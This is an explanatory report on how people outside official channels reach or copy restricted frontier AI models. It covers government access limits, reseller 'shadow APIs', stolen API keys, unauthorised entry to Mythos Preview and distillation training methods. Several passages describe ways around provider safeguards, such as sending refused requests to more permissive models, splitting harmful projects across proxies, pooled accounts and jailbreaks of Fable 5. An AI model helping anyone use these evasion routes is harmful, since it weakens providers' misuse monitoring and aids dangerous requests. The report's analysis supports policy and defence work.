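# Unofficial copies of frontier AI models and the fragmentation that follows limits on access

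## How access to frontier models is limited, and what counts as a copy

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic. Most customers use these models over the internet, while the model itself stays on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. The companies restrict who gets this access, and since June 2026 the US government has sometimes done so too. Some of the people and organisations shut out buy access from a reseller, train their own model on the restricted model's answers, or download a leaked or altered model. These substitutes are usually called unofficial copies, meaning models that reproduce some or all of another model's abilities without its developer's permission or oversight. Others switch to a rival's model, which comes with different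 rules. This can lead to fragmentation, in which AI use and development divide into groups with different models, rules and oversight.

Critics of access limits argue that the limits drive people towards unofficial copies. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a provider withholds when it restricts a model and what a copier obtains.

### Weights, APIs and safeguards

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Customers of a commercial model never receive the weights. Their software sends text to the model and gets text back through an API, a paid online interface, while the model stays on the provider's machines. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise notes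 that users of Anthropic's Fable 5 see its replies but never its weights, architecture or source code.

Since every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can read it, refuse it and connect it to an account. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the company does this. It trains the model to refuse prohibited help with hacking. Classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse, check the answer as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and OpenAI withholds the answer if it is disallowed. A flagged request can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional whose questions look alarming out of context. All such measures, including checks on customers' identities, are called safeguards.

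Most of these safeguards are separate from the model's weights. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers flagged requests that involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that showed signs of distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled flagged requests, and the user was notified. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. According to its early figures, the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, so for most people the two products behaved almost identically.

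Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they ask, and can train it further, for instance to stop it refusing requests. Some developers accept this and publish the weights for download, making the model "open-weight". Once they do, they lose control of it (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An API provider can fix a hole in its filters for every user at once, whereas a developer that has published weights can release a better version, but anyone who kept the old file can still use it.

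### Who gets in

Restricted access means any limit on who may use a model. These limits vary widely in how much the provider must know about its customers.

A provider can exclude whole countries. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but the company acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from those regions still gained access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it therefore extended the ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. The ownership rule does not stop individuals from using VPN services, which disguise a user's location. In its report on the change, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ said that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way.

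Checks on individual customers limit access more selectively. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, under which security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access and, if they qualify, face fewer classifiers that block requests. A customer who fails the check can still use the ordinary product, but won't get help with the more sensitive kinds of security work.

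A stricter limit is to release a model only to vetted organisations. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, giving access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed with a focus on security. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to this work.

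Anthropic warned in its announcement that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and the company hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It first tried this two months later with Fable 5. Such a policy can succeed even if copies eventually appear, as long as defenders have patched enough by then.

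Safety is only part of the reason people lack access to frontier models. In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Leicht points out that serving each additional user takes scarce computing power, unlike selling another software licence. He expects developers to ration access for that reason, as well as for fear of misuse and distillation. He also expects the US government, once it has a formal say over access, to use it as a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes. His forecast is bleak for customers outside the United States, and parts of it came true quickly.

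### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. It also ruled out any mandatory licence. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models by letter.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on the market for three days when Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* on the order reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it and that it imposed export controls. Anthropic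 would need a licence to export either model or transfer it to a foreigner within the United States, and faced penalties if it did so without one. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available. Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many businesses call a model from inside their own tools, coding environments and automated agents, and that a foreign employee's indirect use of the model through one of these could also count as an export. The firm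 called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government's stated reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the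 model, and that a letter of this type, unlike a licence application, did not need sign-off from other departments.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but it disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities in follow-up tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

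This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what available tools already make possible. Anthropic estimates that the technique Amazon reported adds almost no such risk, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. But the tests are Anthropic's own and cover only that technique. They don't show what someone with a better jailbreak could do with a model that Anthropic itself ranked above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic had also disclosed at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute, in a short round of testing, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. The government's case is harder to assess because it published so little. Asked who had done the technical assessment, Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's Center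 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House had already asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to these models or also present in unrestricted ones, including open-weight models.

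The legal dispute centered on the difference between weights and API access. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over weights would probably qualify. The essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt does, because the user receives none of the underlying technology and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay suggests that Commerce would most likely reply that access amounts to release, because a foreign user who can ask enough questions can train a model on the answers, a process called distillation. It counters that the rules on release to foreigners already exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

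Negotiation ended the shutdown before any court ruled on it. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved entities and their foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 stayed blocked. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic promised, among other things, to give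 the government early access to future models and their safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but publicly objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The public release began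 on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reported.

Sources disagree about how far any of this was compulsory. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A week later Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. The Fable 5 shutdown was then a month old, and a developer could reasonably have taken his statement as an instruction. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reviewed what was missing. Outsiders could not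 say at that point which models the framework covered.

### What counts as a copy

People who write about copied AI models use the word for four rather different things.

The loosest use of "copy" covers unofficial access to the original model, for example through a reseller, a stolen account or the break-in to Mythos Preview. Nobody has duplicated the model in these cases. Requests still go to the provider's machines, and its classifiers still run, but the provider is mistaken about who is sending the requests.

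To make a distilled imitation, a developer sends the original model, called the teacher, a very large number of questions and trains a separate model, the student, on the answers. How much of the teacher's ability the student acquires depends on the questions and on the student itself. The process does not transfer any of the teacher's weights, and the student has only the safeguards its maker gives it.

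Leaked weights are a copy in the everyday sense, with every number identical to the original. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but it doesn't include the classifiers, account checks and monitoring, which are separate from the weights.

A modified open-weight model starts from weights that a developer published on purpose. Somebody downloads them, trains them further and often passes the result on. The original licence may well allow this, but the developer does not oversee it. Such a model need not derive from a restricted model, although the categories can overlap. For example, an open-weight model trained on a restricted model's answers is also a distilled imitation.

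| Kind of copy | Is it the same model? | Who runs it? | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reached unofficially | Yes | The original provider | Yes, by closing the account or route once it finds it |
| Distilled imitation | No, a new model with some of the same abilities | Its maker, or anyone its maker gives it to | No, the provider can only refuse further answers |
| Leaked weights | Yes | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | No |
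| Modified open-weight model | No, an altered version of a published model | Anyone who downloads it | No |

### The claim that limits backfire

The political argument against limiting access is mostly about rivals. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE written while both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were under restriction, warned that the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in selling competing models abroad. The safety argument is about copies, and part of it comes from Anthropic, which warned at Fable 5's launch that distillation could spread near-frontier abilities in models released without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gave this as a reason to guard access more closely, but critics of restriction can draw the opposite conclusion from the same concern.

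Their argument has four steps. A company or government limits access to a model. The people it shuts out still want what the model can do, and the official alternatives don't satisfy them. Some of them therefore turn to unofficial routes they would otherwise not have used. There they find models with weaker safeguards, or none, and nobody watching for misuse. The third step is the claim that the limit caused the move to unofficial routes, so a laboratory that would have distilled the model anyway, to save money or to catch up with a competitor, is not evidence that the limit backfired.

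## Reaching the original model through resellers and stolen credentials

People shut out of a frontier model can often still buy access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for third-party services that sell access to a restricted model without authorisation and without disclosing how they reach it. By contrast, the marketplace OpenRouter discloses where it sends customers' requests, and Microsoft's Azure openly resells OpenAI's models. Chinese developers call shadow APIs "transfer stations". In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Qian found that these services operate openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao, and that their customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists.

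### The path of a request

A programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for a coding project can open an account with a reseller and pay in yuan through Alipay or WeChat. The programmer needs neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card, and changes one setting so that the coding software sends its requests to the reseller's server, outside China, instead of Anthropic's. The reseller forwards each request through one of a pool of accounts it controls. Anthropic's classifiers check the request and the model answers it, as they would for any customer. The answer returns through the reseller's server, so the reseller can log both the request and the answer in full.

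Few resellers do all of this alone. Account merchants open or acquire accounts in bulk, and other traders supply the phone numbers and payment cards needed to sign up. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an identity document and a live selfie. Qian heard in informal conversations that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person. Further down the chain, small dealers buy access wholesale and resell it. Because the work is divided, the account suppliers and customers remain when a provider shuts down one operator, and a replacement can appear quickly.

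Shadow APIs are easy to start. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on free, open-source software for pooling accounts and routing requests. Fifteen of the 17 disclosed no operator whose identity a customer could verify. One of the 17 belonged to a lab at a prestigious Chinese university, and the lab listed some of the models as being of unknown source. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

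### Prices and profits

Providers bill by the token, a short fragment of text. According to Qian, Chinese resellers typically charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of 70–90%.

Some of that discount comes from cheap accounts. Resellers collect the free credit given to new accounts, buy other customers' unused quota, and use corporate and educational discounts. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, because heavy use of a $200 plan would cost far more at pay-per-token rates. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian could not establish what share of the pool they make up.

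A reseller can also cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model and keeping the difference, since the customer sees only the name of a model and an answer. A provider normally charges much less for text it has already processed in the same conversation, but when the reseller moves the customer to a different account, the customer loses that discount and pays full price again. Qian suspects that some resellers do this on purpose, although from outside it looks the same as ordinary account rotation.

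Even so, these methods alone don't easily explain prices at 10% or less of the official one. Several Chinese developers whom Qian cites say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the customers' logs. Nobody has published a reseller's accounts, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of Qian's findings, cautions that the findings rest largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

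Zhang and colleagues found different prices in the services they tested in late 2025. One sold OpenAI's and Google's models at a discount of a little under 30%, another charged 9% more than the official price for the same models, and a third matched OpenAI's prices exactly. The researchers did not test Claude, so both sets of prices may be right, but they suggest different customers. Someone who pays 9% over the official price presumably can't get the model officially, or finds it too much trouble, so the access limit probably explains the purchase. A price of 10% of the official rate would tempt people who could open an official account. The same three services also sold models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose products are freely available in China, in one case at five times DeepSeek's own price. Some of the resellers' appeal may therefore be the convenience of one account for many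 models. So the size of the grey market is a poor measure of how many people the limits have pushed into it.

### What buyers get for their money

The best evidence on the quality of resold access comes from the audit by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. They started with 2,113 papers that had public code and were accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, adding each new service to the search until no more turned up. This produced 17 services and 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the researchers behind these papers worked in places such as China, where some providers don't offer their models. The method finds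 only services that researchers use and name in published code by address, so it may miss much of the market that serves companies and hobbyists.

From September to December 2025, the team closely tested three of the 17 services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. (Qian's article describes the audit as covering all 17.) The team labelled the three services A, E and H and bought access to the same eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints (combinations of service and model).

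The researchers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to check which model was answering at each endpoint. LLMmap sends an endpoint a set of carefully chosen questions, measures how far the answers are from those of known models in a reference library, and reports the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

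| Sold as | Service | Closest match | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | Much smaller open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Small open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat | Same family, without extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Older version |
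| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash | Newer version |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model of the same family |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model of the same family |

The headline figure combines different kinds of mismatch. At six endpoints the match was a plainly weaker model, as one would expect from a reseller cutting costs. Service A charged the full official price for a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B. At four endpoints, however, the match was a newer or larger model than the customer had paid for. A reseller has little obvious reason to make that substitution deliberately, though it might if a supplier had stopped carrying the older model.

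A failed fingerprint is good evidence that an endpoint is not serving the model it advertises, but weaker evidence of which model it is serving. The researchers tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three serving substitute models. It wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. At those rates, fewer than one of the 24 results should be a false alarm. But the tool can only identify the 60 models in its library, and all the substitutes in this trial came from that library. If a reseller used a model outside it, the tool would still return the closest match in the library.

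This may have happened with GPT-5. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, the supposed GPT-5 at services A and E scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, scored only 3.33% on the same test when the researchers ran it directly, so GLM-4-9B probably did not give those answers. A second statistical test, which checks only whether two sets of answers plausibly come from the same source, also distinguished both services' GPT-5 from the official version. Customers therefore probably got something other than the standard product, but it could have been a different substitute or a mixture of models that varied from request to request. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a substitution rather than proof, and they draw no conclusion about what an operator intended.

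A model that passes the fingerprint check may still perform worse than it does on the official API. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three services, yet its score on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37% at each of them. It also lost 40 percentage points or more on a test of legal reasoning. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut or switched off its reasoning time to save money. Truncated prompts or wrong settings could also explain the drop. All three services agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. These rates are so close that the three losses probably have a common source, such as a shared supplier or setting, but the audit could not identify the cause.

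Some endpoints performed close to the official API. GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict as the official API on more than 92% of the medical questions at all three services, and service E was on average within 3 percentage points of the official scores in mathematics and science. But buyers have no easy way to tell in advance how well an endpoint will perform. Across the 24 endpoints, higher prices were not associated with smaller losses of accuracy.

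The researchers also tested safety, using harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreak techniques. Another AI model then rated how harmful each answer was. The resold models scored lower than the official ones in some tests and higher in others. Under one technique, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on Google's API but only about 0.67 at the three resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at service A against 0.02 officially, and 0.05 against 0.01 on a second set of requests. Those increases are large as ratios but tiny in absolute terms. The drops are bigger, but they don't necessarily mean better safeguards, since a weaker model may fail to understand a disguised request. A safety researcher who unknowingly tested Gemini through one of these services would have underestimated the risk from the official model. But the audit gives little support to the idea that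 resold models generally lack safeguards.

### What the provider loses

Even when a reseller passes every request to the original model, the provider no longer knows who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several cases where that mattered.

Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account used a randomly generated email address, connected through servers that hid its location, and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, including the experimental design and dosing. The project aimed to show that deleting a certain gene weakens the virus. That finding would be useful for making a virus safer, but it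 would also show which gene to preserve or strengthen to make one more dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because its stated purpose was to weaken the virus.

In a case like this, the text of a request isn't enough to decide whether to answer it. It would help to know which laboratory was asking and what else the same person had asked. OpenAI's reviews of flagged accounts depend on the same kind of information. Pooled accounts make that information less reliable. One account's history mixes many people's questions, so a suspicious pattern may not come from any one person. Resellers also rotate accounts, so one person's questions may be scattered across several histories. Qian points out that somebody could split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts and send them through different proxies, which would make the pattern much harder to find.

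A provider can often recognise a reseller from its proxies and message volume. In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic traced the account to proxies also used by an account farm that the company had already banned, and the volume of messages was unusual for one person. But a provider can't readily tell the reseller's customers apart, so a ban cuts off the virologist along with everyone else on the account, and all of them can move to another account.

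Another case shows how little a ban may achieve. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system better. The application named a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't sell Claude. The platform routed traffic through the United States and used a service that doesn't store conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network, but the operator regained access within days.

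The classifiers blocked every exchange about the application that Anthropic reviewed. But the platform's developer had noticed that refusals annoyed customers, and added a feature that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After the ban, the developer sent biology questions to more permissive models from the start. A reseller that offers several models can thus find the weakest safeguards for its customers, who may not know it is happening. This is some of the most direct evidence for the last step of the argument that limits backfire. However, the blocked requests concerned dangerous biology, so looser regional limits would not have made Claude answer them. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

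Resale also helps people with plainly dishonest aims. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps, and in two weeks in April 2026 these personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio relied on resellers to get accounts in bulk and replace them as needed. All these cases come from Anthropic's investigations, and the company chose to publish the most notable ones. They show what resale makes possible, but not how often resellers' customers use the model for anything more harmful than writing code.

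### Stolen credentials

Many resold accounts belong to someone who doesn't know they are being resold. Software identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner for whatever the software does. Companies often accidentally expose keys in mobile apps, websites and public code, and thieves constantly search for them. Anthropic reports that thieves sell many of these keys through brokers to resellers, who use each key until it runs out. In the cases Anthropic describes, the keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

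Fraudulent resellers can also supply stolen credentials. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, sent its customers' requests to a different model, and gave the customers software that stole their Anthropic logins. It then sold the logins to other resellers.

Attackers also use stolen keys themselves. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 organisations. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The key's owner pays for the computing power, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Attackers would have these advantages even if Claude were on sale everywhere, so their use of stolen keys is weak evidence that access limits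 create the demand. Stolen keys are worse for the provider than ordinary resellers because the account belongs to a real customer with a normal history, and cutting it off hurts that customer.

### The trade in transcripts

A reseller's log of a coding session is good material for distillation because it contains the programmer's instructions, parts of the project's code, every step the model took and often some sign of whether the result worked. Qian reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers said resellers were selling these logs, but she could not verify that this happened systematically or find out who bought them. She also found several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear account of where they had come from.

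In September Anthropic alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained models partly on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through third-party apps or routing services, which recorded and sold their conversations. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts SenseTime bought or how much they improved its models. If the allegation is right, catching a copier's accounts is a weaker defence, because a company that buys transcripts never has to send Claude a request. The requests come from real people asking ordinary questions, and nothing in their traffic points to the eventual buyer.

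Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own proxy service to resell access to models, using a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. The choice of models fits that explanation, but it would also suit a business that only wanted to sell Chinese customers models they can't buy elsewhere. Either business would have reason to hide its owner from Anthropic. Anthropic's conclusion about the purpose remains an inference because the published evidence doesn't include a training set that came from the service.

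Either way, the programmer in Shanghai may be handing over data as well as money, and the data may belong to someone else. A request to a coding assistant can contain an employer's source code, passwords and customer records. According to Qian, some Chinese developers have responded by building their own proxies and publishing instructions for others. That keeps the reseller from reading the conversation, but the provider still can't see who is using the model.

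### The entry to Mythos Preview

The models in the cases above were on general sale, at least in some countries, but Claude Mythos Preview was open only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using it since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation its reporters had seen.

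The outsiders belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord. One member's work for an Anthropic contractor gave the group part of the access it needed, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. The group then guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The reports describe use of the hosted model, not theft of its weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline. The group was reportedly still using the model when Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks later.

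Members of the Discord group had been "building simple websites" with the model, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, and Bloomberg reported no cyberattacks. One member also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack, had not yet received access to Mythos Preview.

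Anthropic confirmed much less than this. On 22 April it said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It did not confirm how many people got in or what they did, so the reassuring detail about websites rests on the group's own account.

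David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a breach "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That seems fair. He also inferred that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easy this breach had been. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also described a Russian-speaking criminal who had attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, none of which worked.

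The known breach was very small compared with the resale of ordinary models. Qian cites an earlier finding by Anthropic that a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The Discord group was a few people with a contractor's help, and no report suggests that they sold access to anyone. A short list of approved users leaves resellers few accounts to buy or steal. But the harm from a breach also depends on who gets in. Because the model could find flaws in every major operating system, one capable attacker might have done more damage in those two weeks than thousands of programmers looking for cheap tokens.

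## Copying a model by training on its answers

A reseller's customer loses access to the model as soon as the provider closes the account, but a developer that has distilled the model, by training its own model on the answers, keeps whatever capabilities its model gained.

Much distillation is routine. AI companies distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and some developers of open-weight models let others distil theirs. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has forbidden it. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict it without the company's permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Distillation itself isn't illegal, according to the same investigation. Companies usually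 call the unauthorised kind "adversarial" or "illicit", though Anthropic defines illicit distillation more narrowly, as a covert campaign on an industrial scale.

### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first chooses prompts. The student model improves most at the tasks the prompts cover, so someone who wants a better programming model collects programming problems. In one of the Chinese papers that Reuters reviewed, dated November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

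Software then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since the team can train on the solution to a hard problem as often as it likes.

The developer next removes bad answers, because the student would learn them too. A program can check a mathematical result against the known solution or run code to see whether it works. Other answers need a judge, often another model. Alibaba researchers described this kind of filtering in an April 2025 paper. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

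The next step is fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The student is normally a working language model already, and fine-tuning alone can be enough. In January 2025 DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, write about 800,000 worked solutions, and kept those that were correct and readable. It then used them to fine-tune six existing Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) stresses that the method was simple, since DeepSeek used no other kind of training on these students.

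Many developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If a program can check the results, the developer doesn't need the teacher for this stage. But a simple program can't judge the quality of a business plan or an explanation, so a developer may ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts. The teacher can also write the problems. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes a variant in which the copier asks the teacher to explain its grading in full, including how it spots errors and weighs criteria, and then uses the explanation as training material too.

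The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning strengthen each other. A student model that fails every problem in a set earns no reward and learns nothing from it. After fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions, it can solve some of the problems, so reinforcement learning has successes to build on. A fairly small amount of teacher data may therefore lead to much larger gains than those seen right after fine-tuning.

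### The two training objectives

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, and the amount of information it uses about the teacher can vary.

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the teacher's answer. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $V$ for the vocabulary. The teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ of coming next. The student gives it $q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Someone who can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them by making this quantity as small as possible:

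$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

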